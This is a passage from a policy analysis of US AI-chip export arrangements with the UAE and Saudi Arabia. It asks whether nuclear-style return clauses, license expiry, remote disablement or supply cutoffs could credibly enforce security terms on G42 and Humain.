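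G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez describes these as G42's own decisions, so reversing them might not breach the agreement.

If G42 breaches its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. This is the clearest remedy in any of the Gulf deals, but it depends on Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and would lose money if G42 did badly. The US government is not a party to the agreement, so it presumably could not start the arbitration. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether G42 would have time to correct a breach or whether Microsoft could end the agreement over one.

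The agreement also appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, not G42's projects with other suppliers. In September 2024, the US government approved AI chips for a Microsoft-operated site, with limits on access and use. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, under the Biden administration's licenses. It had since received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400, to be filled with fewer, much faster chips.

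### The Emirati framework and campus

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for cooperation on AI. Its main project was a G42 campus that would use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a plan for the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

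That number comes from reports of a preliminary agreement, and Chavez notes that the total quantity and duration were uncertain. American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would reportedly get 400,000 of the chips each year for their own data centers in the Emirates, and G42 would get 100,000. In the campus's first phase, called Stargate UAE, G42 would own the site, while OpenAI and other American companies would run the AI models and cloud services.

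Chavez expected the licenses to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors. But as of October 2025, the governments had not settled the detailed security conditions or how to enforce them. The White House had also announced that the Emirates would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

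The campus is behind the schedule its backers announced. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of its capacity but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In May 2025, Humain announced two projects that would give American companies very different amounts of control. In one, worth more than $5 billion, Amazon would run the cloud services and Humain would build and run its own AI models on them. In the other, Humain would own and operate data centers full of Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000 Blackwell-generation GB300s. Chavez found no public security agreement like Microsoft's for either project.

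The US and Saudi governments announced their own AI partnership that November, when the crown prince visited Washington. The White House said it would give Saudi Arabia access to American AI systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence, but the announcement included no procedure for handling a breach.

During the visit, the United States also approved chip purchases by G42 and Humain. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the details may not have been final at the time of the announcement. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making the requirements public.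 The department promised to monitor compliance but did not say how it would respond to a violation.

Reuters put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. Humain had announced the same day that it planned to buy 600,000, so the approval covered about 6 percent of what it wanted. That gave Humain a strong reason to comply while it waited for the rest.

Humain probably still needs a license for each purchase. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 chip rule restored license requirements for three groups of countries, and Saudi Arabia has long been in one of them because of concerns about missile technology.

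### Nine months without licenses

The Emirates got much better terms in July 2026. A BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows Emirati government agencies and eight American companies to receive advanced AI chips there without a license. G42 and its cloud division, Core42, can do the same, but their permission expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Exporters still need licenses to supply anyone else in the country.

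In the introduction to the rule, BIS says that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. The regulation itself doesn't mention their nationality. As written, the permission would lapse even if G42 became a U.S. company, unless BIS issued a notice extending it.

It is also unclear what becoming American would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) cites export-control experts who said they had never seen such a requirement. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. The second seems closer to what the Emirates have discussed. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, reports that Emirati officials had indicated that American investors would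 own most of the company.

The July rule may also have weakened the compliance terms. BIS normally imposes security and reporting duties as conditions of a license, and the chips G42 bought under its November 2025 approval presumably still carry those conditions. But chips shipped to G42 since July 10 need no license, and the company's entry in the rule lists no duty to report, allow audits or meet a security standard. G42 may have accepted such duties elsewhere. If it hasn't, BIS gave up its most direct way of imposing them.

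Chavez had already warned about a related problem he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then another building, and eventually run a site much larger than the one American officials reviewed. License-free imports make this easier because G42 no longer has to apply before each expansion.

General limits on how buyers use the chips still apply to G42, now including the November 2026 rule on large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers must warn new buyers that starting such rentals later will require American permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data center won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited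 use. Every Gulf data center that wants more American chips therefore has to screen its customers, whatever its own deal requires.

### What could the United States do about a breach?

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Known or expected terms | Stated remedy or end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft, in G42's data centers | No Chinese customers; quarterly compliance committee | Financial penalties; arbitration in London |
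| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Mostly American companies | Matching investment; limits on Chinese technology and staff; logs, audits and inspections | None announced |
| US–Saudi partnership, November 2025 | Amazon or Humain, depending on the project | Protection of American technology | None announced |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Not stated | Security and reporting requirements | None stated |
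| UAE rule, July 2026 | G42, Core42, Emirati agencies and eight American companies | General limits on use | G42's and Core42's permission expires April 6, 2027 |

None of the public terms defines a serious breach, gives a company time to correct one, or sets out how to suspend or terminate a deal. The nuclear agreements with Britain and India cover most of these points. For the chips, BIS would have to rely on its general powers to revoke licenses and punish violations. It could also remove G42 from the July rule early. BIS issued that rule without a public comment period and put it into effect at once, so it could presumably reverse the rule just as fast.

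The expiry date is useful to the United States because G42's permission ends if officials do nothing, so they don't have to accuse G42 of wrongdoing or prove it. Section 129, by contrast, stops nuclear exports only after a president acts.

But expiry affects only further supply. Suppose G42 has 60,000 chips running in April 2027 and BIS lets the permission lapse. G42's suppliers would need a license to send it more chips. G42 would also need one to transfer its chips to most other companies in the Emirates, because the rule covers transfers within the country. It could keep using all 60,000 itself for any permitted purpose.

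### How has Washington used its leverage?

American officials have used chip licenses to obtain investment. In early October 2025, press reports said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding back approvals until the Emirates finalized their promised investments in the United States. About a week later, BIS had reportedly approved some Nvidia sales, but none to G42, after the Emirates made concrete plans to match the sales dollar for dollar with U.S. investment. This kind of delay needs no breach clause to work, because the Emirates had no right to the chips.

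The July rule rewarded the Emirates for military help, which BIS described as a "key role" in the American campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026. BIS also cited the country's export controls and its work with American officials against smuggling. The Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reports that Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and that Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better access to chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that helping in a war does not show that a country can keep a data center secure.

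Critics in Congress suspect another motive. Days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the chip decision "smells like" an illegal exchange of favors. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives.

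The next decision is due in April 2027, and officials could again tie it to matters other than compliance. EnterpriseAM suggests they may want a way out if chips reach China, leverage in talks over the Emirates' $1.4 trillion investment pledge, or an American stake in G42. The Emirates have leverage too, because they have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and the United States wants to keep its military bases there.

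G42 is exposed to pressure inside the United States. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that the company has built up four times as much computing capacity there as in the Emirates. American courts and agencies can reach those machines without Emirati help. The promise to match Gulf data centers with American ones would put more Emirati property within their reach.

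### What did the war with Iran do to the data centers?

On March 1, 2026, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. A second Bahraini site was damaged in April. These were ordinary cloud-computing sites, not the new AI campus. Fire, power cuts and the water used to put out the fires all caused damage. By September, Amazon had restored only five services in each country, with more than 130 still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain.

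Amazon's customers moved their data rather than their machines. Liu and Eadicicco (2026), in *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*, report that Amazon helped them shift their work to data centers in other regions. The Emirates normally keep tight control over where domestic companies store data, but they let some companies send it abroad. Amazon later said it had run out of ways to recover data in Bahrain for customers who had not moved in time.

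There are no public reports of anyone shipping AI chips out of the Gulf for safety. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction on more than $100 billion of projects has mostly continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs. Microsoft is still building a 200-megawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates are revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus and may spread it across several sites, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened to punish Gulf governments and companies that provide land, money or energy to AI companies helping Iran's enemies.

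Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reports that after the first strikes, Jesse Marks, who runs an advisory firm, recommended contracts that let operators move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes. If political relations broke down, a clause like that would also let an American operator take its models and its customers' data out of the Gulf almost at once, though the chips would stay behind.

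Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy in a single attack, but it would also give American inspectors more sites to visit and slow any physical recovery of the chips.

### Is a return clause unnecessary if American companies run the machines?

The argument that it is unnecessary starts with who gets the chips. American companies would reportedly receive 400,000 of every 500,000, so they would own most of the machines and could close a customer's account from the United States. They would also see every day how customers use the chips. At Tarapur, by contrast, an Indian utility ran the reactors, and the United States depended on IAEA inspectors to learn what happened to the fuel.

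This argument doesn't cover the other fifth of the Emirati chips, or the data centers that Humain will run itself. If the Emirates received the full 500,000 chips a year for two years, G42 would own about 200,000 of them. At roughly $28,600 each, the price implied by the Humain and G42 approvals, G42's chips would cost about $5.7 billion. The United States could stop sending more, but no published term would let it buy those chips back or require G42 to turn them off.

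The division could also change after delivery. Under the July rule, nobody needs a license to transfer chips within the Emirates if the recipient and all the users are approved. As worded, the rule would let an American company sell its machines to G42 without a BIS license, at least until April 2027. A return clause or a ban on such sales would prevent American control from ending that way.

Even where American companies stay in charge, the host government could seize the machines, and Chavez notes that a local partner usually owns the building. The companies' interests may also differ from Washington's. Gulf money helps finance American AI companies, and a company that depends on that money would be slow to report a suspicious customer or shut down a profitable site unless the US government ordered it to.

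Making G42 an American company would solve part of this problem, because its managers would have to obey American orders. But it would also damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments in the Middle East and Africa run AI systems on its machines while keeping legal control over them. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer, since American investigators with a warrant could demand the data.

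A return clause wouldn't help much against a government that had seized a data center, for the same reason it wouldn't help against a country that had just tested a bomb. It would be more useful in a milder dispute, where the host government still wanted American goods and mainly disagreed with the United States about price and timing. The power to close accounts is more useful than a right of return for chips that American companies own and run. For chips that G42 and Humain own, a return clause agreed before delivery would give the United States a claim that no published term gives it.

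## Would a right to end or recall AI chip exports be credible?

A return clause would influence G42 only if the company believed that the United States might use it. A buyer has good reason to believe this when the supplier can act, would find out about a breach, and would impose a penalty that hurts the buyer even if doing so also harmed its own interests.

The threat can fail if either detection or punishment is unlikely, because the chance of being punished is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose a company in Norvia could earn $100 million by secretly renting its chips to a forbidden customer, and would lose $500 million if the United States punished it. The company sees a 50 percent chance that Washington would find out and a 30 percent chance that it would then act. The chance of punishment is therefore 15 percent and the expected loss is $75 million, which is less than the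 company would earn by cheating. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 80 percent, the expected loss would be $120 million and the company would do better to comply.

### Is the United States able to act?

The United States can stop its own exports of fuel or chips by refusing licenses, but the buyer may have other sellers. India replaced American fuel with French, Chinese and Russian fuel. The United States is in a much stronger position with chips for now. O'Keefe (2024), who proposes nuclear-style rules for AI in *Chips for Peace*, estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

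This resembles the near-monopoly on enrichment that the United States had around 1970. But the US government owned the enrichment plants, whereas for chips it relies on factories and machines in other countries.

For both nuclear exports and AI chips, the threat of a recall is much weaker than the threat of ending exports, because a recall depends on the host government's cooperation. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) describes chips sold to China as "gone forever".

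### Would Washington notice a breach?

A nuclear test is hard to hide because seismometers in other countries record it. Smaller breaches are easier to hide, but inspectors can still estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made and count fuel assemblies, and any missing assembly has to be explained.

Misuse of computing power is hard to detect because nothing goes missing, and the same chips could train a medical model one week and a military one the next. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that customers can spread a large training job over several data centers, rent through shell companies and disguise where they are connecting from. Cloud companies can inspect their customers' work but generally say they don't. American officials see even less when the buyer owns the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export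 Control Landscape* (2026) describes the license terms for H200 chips as difficult to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

The most measurable kind of misuse is a very large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them.

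Even a measurable breach could be over before anyone responded. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a central estimate of 5×10²⁵ operations for the largest training run at the start of 2025. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts the newer GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, 35,000 GB200s could finish a run of that size in about 17 days. By comparison, the IAEA plans its inspections assuming that a government would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into a bomb.

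### How soon would a cutoff hurt?

A power reactor replaces about a third of its core every 18 to 24 months. Suppose Norvia's reactor, on an 18-month cycle, refuels in January 2027, and the United States cuts off its fuel in March. The next reload is due in July 2028. Without it, the reactor loses power over the following weeks or months and then shuts down. The cutoff therefore takes about 16 months to have any effect, or about 34 months if Norvia has one reload in storage.

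Suppose Norvia also has 35,000 AI chips, the number the United States approved for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025. In March 2027 Norvia loses access to new chips, spare parts and repairs. The share of chips still working *t* years later is about e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the number of failures per chip per year.

The most recent published count, in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), is 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, or 0.22 failures per chip per year. At this rate, if every failure destroyed a chip, Norvia would have about 17,900 chips left after three years.

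But many failures don't destroy any hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting the training program on the same hardware fixed 73 percent of failures, and another in which it fixed only 22.7 percent. Many of the rest may need only a reset, which requires no spare parts.

| Basis for the failure rate | Failures per chip per year | Chips working after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, if every failure destroys a chip | 0.22 | 17,900 (51%) |
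| Lablup, if restarts fix 73 percent | 0.06 | 29,200 (83%) |
| Meta, if every hardware interruption destroys a chip | 0.08 | 27,400 (78%) |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012–2019 | 0.30 | 14,200 (41%) |

The Meta figure comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 chips. The paper attributes 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. The table assumes eight chips per server. The resulting figure overstates the loss of chips, because the hardware faults included broken drives and network cables, which Norvia could buy elsewhere. The Titan rate, which *GATE* uses, describes much older chips.

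The 83 percent estimate is probably closest to the truth. Lablup traced ten of its failures to specific GPU errors, and Nvidia's guidance for all ten is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. Faults were concentrated in a few machines, with three of the 63 servers accounting for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. Norvia could retire its worst servers and use them for parts. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a French supercomputer center uses GPUs intensively for five to six years and then for several more years in lighter work.

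Some evidence suggests that losing repairs would hurt more than this. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many failures required repair by the vendor. If 2 percent of Norvia's working machines failed every month and nobody could fix them, 48 percent would still be working after three years, or 16 percent if the rate were 5 percent a month. Lablup's sample is also small enough that chance alone could have produced 10 failures or 27 instead of 17.

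Norvia would also fall behind. The GB200 came out about two years after the H100. If chips keep improving by a factor of 2.5 every two years, new ones will be about four times as fast after three years. A rival that began with the same cluster and replaced every chip would then have nearly five times Norvia's computing power if 83 percent of Norvia's chips survived, and nearly eight times if only half did.

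Yet Norvia could do more with its old chips than it could on the day of the cutoff. Egan reports that better methods halve the computing power needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months. Over three years, that reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 23. If Norvia could use those methods, its surviving chips could train a model that would have required a cluster about 19 times as large in 2027.

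A fuel cutoff eventually stops the reactor, while a chip cutoff makes the buyer less competitive. Losing access to new chips would hurt a company trying to build the world's best models, but a government that only wanted to run surveillance software, or models it already had, could continue for years.

### What would an off switch change?

With remote disablement, a chip cutoff would hurt Norvia sooner than a fuel cutoff. If Norvia's chips needed a new permission code every 90 days, all 35,000 would stop working by June 2027, more than a year before the reactor ran short of fuel. The United States could also withhold codes for only some of the chips, and issue new ones if Norvia corrected the breach. A recall can't be adjusted in these ways once the chips have left the country.

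In 2024, CNAS, a Washington research institute, proposed putting a protected security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module could support different kinds of control. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill before Congress as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but the wording it quotes only prohibits reading the act as requiring them.

An off switch would neither help officials detect a breach nor undo one. A trained model is a file, and at two bytes per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up four terabytes, which fits on one or two drives. Norvia could copy the model before its chips stopped and run it on a smaller set of chips from somewhere else. The results of past work, such as a weapon design or a decoded message, are even easier to keep.

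Most of what a partner gains from nuclear material is physical. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a ship can carry it away. A trained model is more like enrichment know-how, which the return clause in Section 123 does not cover. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that a country could break an agreement and keep both the computing power and the models it had received.

### Would a president choose to act?

Stopping chip sales costs the United States far more than stopping fuel sales. A year's fuel for one large reactor is worth about $60 million, at the price assumed earlier for India. At the price implied by the Gulf approvals, 35,000 chips are worth $1 billion, and the 600,000 that Humain wants about $17 billion. Nvidia would therefore have strong reasons to lobby against a cutoff.

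The government may also lose money if it cuts off exports. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that President Trump allowed sales of advanced chips to China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. Some officials also see exports as a goal in themselves. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that "Winning the AI race = market share". Buyers therefore have reason to doubt that Washington would give up a large customer over a small breach.

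Chavez adds that revoking licenses is expensive and politically damaging, and usually happens only after the harm is done. Tan argues that the United States can use some of these measures only once. If it blocked Chinese companies from renting American chips, those companies would work harder to replace the chips, and the United States would have less leverage over them next time. China can also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. The Gulf states invest in American industry but have no comparable leverage over it.

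The 2025 halt in H20 sales showed that the United States will stop supply abruptly, even without accusing a customer of a breach. This makes the threat of a cutoff more credible but gives buyers less reason to comply, because a threat changes behavior only if the buyer also believes that good conduct will keep the chips coming. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that Chinese firms have learned from repeated controls that they can lose access without warning, and now prefer weaker chips they can rely on.

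### Could the buyer turn to someone else?

In 2026 a buyer that lost American chips could not easily replace them with Chinese ones. Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. In March, Tom's Hardware wrote that there was no clear alternative to Nvidia for training new models, though there were alternatives for running them.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to press reports in September 2025. Chavez cites research suggesting that a 910C runs models at about 60 percent of the speed of an H100. By that measure, the planned output would equal roughly 144,000 GB200s, less than a third of what the Emirates alone hoped to import each year. Huawei may have missed or exceeded its plan, and Chinese customers would probably take most of the chips. But Norvia would need only a small share of that output to run models it had already trained.

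American restrictions have strengthened Chinese demand for domestic chips. The newsletter AI Central reports that Shanghai and other city governments began requiring state-owned data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. It also reports that Chinese customs officers were told in early 2026 to block imports of the H200, just after Washington had allowed its sale. But China launched its third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, and by then it had wanted its own chip industry for years. American controls are at most part of the reason for this demand, much as unreliable American fuel supplies were at most part of the reason Europe built its own enrichment plants.

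European governments have so far put more effort into controlling cloud services than into replacing Nvidia. In France, the cloud company Bleu offers Microsoft's services under local control, and Germany's T-Systems has a similar partnership with Google. These arrangements would make it harder for American officials to obtain data or close accounts, but they still depend on American technology. Egan reports that even close allies have called for computing power from outside the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that President Biden's plan to limit partners' chip imports would cause resentment instead of cooperation. The Trump administration dropped the plan in 2025.

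The Gulf states are still trying to buy as many American chips as they can, so the threat of a cutoff should be strongest there. That threat will weaken if they finish their main data centers or if Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough. Copying the chip industry should take longer than copying enrichment did. Urenco made its first commercial deliveries six years after its founding, but chipmaking requires hundreds of specialized suppliers in several countries.

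### Who has proposed nuclear-style terms?

O'Keefe's plan comes closest to the nuclear model. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members, and deny chips to countries outside the agreement. An international organization would set standards and send inspectors, and members would review one another. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and AI software.

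He also points out that the comparison is limited, because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. His plan would work best if private companies did most of the advanced AI work and governments regulated them honestly. A government building military AI itself would have less reason to admit inspectors.

*U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain 2026) proposes a narrower measure for the Emirates, in which each year's chip imports would depend on the country's compliance so far, judged by how often and when chips were diverted. This relies on control of future supply, where American leverage is greatest. But counting only known diversions could reward a partner for hiding them and penalize one that reported them.

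Chavez recommends three layers: an agreement between governments, standard rules for approved data centers, and contracts between companies. The agreement could set limits on computing power, and the contracts could apply those limits day to day. Other proposals would avoid the recall problem by keeping the chips under American control. RAND wants the United States to rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips, and the Institute for Progress wants the government's AI export program to include cloud services run by American companies.

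Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That objection is weaker for a clause in an agreement with the Emirates, which depend more on American chips than China does and want to keep buying them.

### What would a workable clause need?

Both main Gulf buyers of AI chips have already accepted a U.S. right to demand the return of reactors and fuel. The Emirates did so in 2009, and Saudi Arabia did so in the agreement announced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also uses the nuclear label "Gold Standard" to describe cooperation on AI. A return clause for chips would therefore be a familiar idea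 to both governments, but a credible one would need at least five things.

The agreement should define a breach by listing events that an inspector can verify, such as moving chips to another site without permission, refusing an inspection, or renting more than a set amount of computing power to a forbidden customer. It could also require notice before any training run above a certain size. But a harmful project may need very few chips, and a limit on training runs goes out of date quickly. If training efficiency improves at Egan's rate, a model that just reached the limit in 2027 would need less than a twentieth of that computing power in 2030.

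Nuclear agreements can rely on the IAEA as a neutral fact-finder, but no similar body exists for chips. The American framework with the Emirates calls for a working group of the two governments to monitor progress, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Such a group could settle small disputes, but neither side would accept its partner as a judge in a serious one. Washington would be reluctant to let outsiders decide whether its export rules had been broken, and the buyer would not want foreign inspectors near government data. One compromise would let the United States stop new shipments on its own judgment but require an independent finding before it disabled or recalled chips.

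**Graduated steps.** The United States could begin with a warning, then pause deliveries, then limit some of the chips, and demand their return only as a last resort. A small penalty is easier to impose, so a buyer is more likely to expect it. But a company could finish a 17-day training run while diplomats were still discussing the warning. If the chips had an off switch, the United States could freeze them temporarily during those discussions, though a false alarm could shut down an innocent customer.

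**Compensation.** A private owner may have done nothing wrong, so a promise to buy the chips back would make a recall easier to defend in local courts. The price would be harder to settle than for fresh nuclear fuel, because chips lose value fast. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that Nvidia's A100 had lost 84 percent of its value on the second-hand market by March 2026, almost six years after its release. After a similar fall, chips that cost $1 billion would be worth about $160 million, far too little to replace the owner's computing power. Paying more would mean asking Congress for money to reward a country that had just broken an agreement. The buyer could instead pay a deposit and lose it after a breach, but few buyers would accept this if the United States alone decided what counted as a breach.

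If the president can waive any breach, the buyer will bargain with the president instead of complying. To limit that power, the clause could stop new exports automatically after an independent finding of a breach, unless Congress passed a law to continue them. This would prevent the president from keeping exports going by vetoing a congressional resolution, as he can under Section 129. But an automatic rule would treat a minor breach by an ally the same as a serious one by an opponent, and Congress might be slow to correct a mistake. In 1978, nuclear fuel exports to Western Europe stopped automatically even though no European government had broken its agreement.
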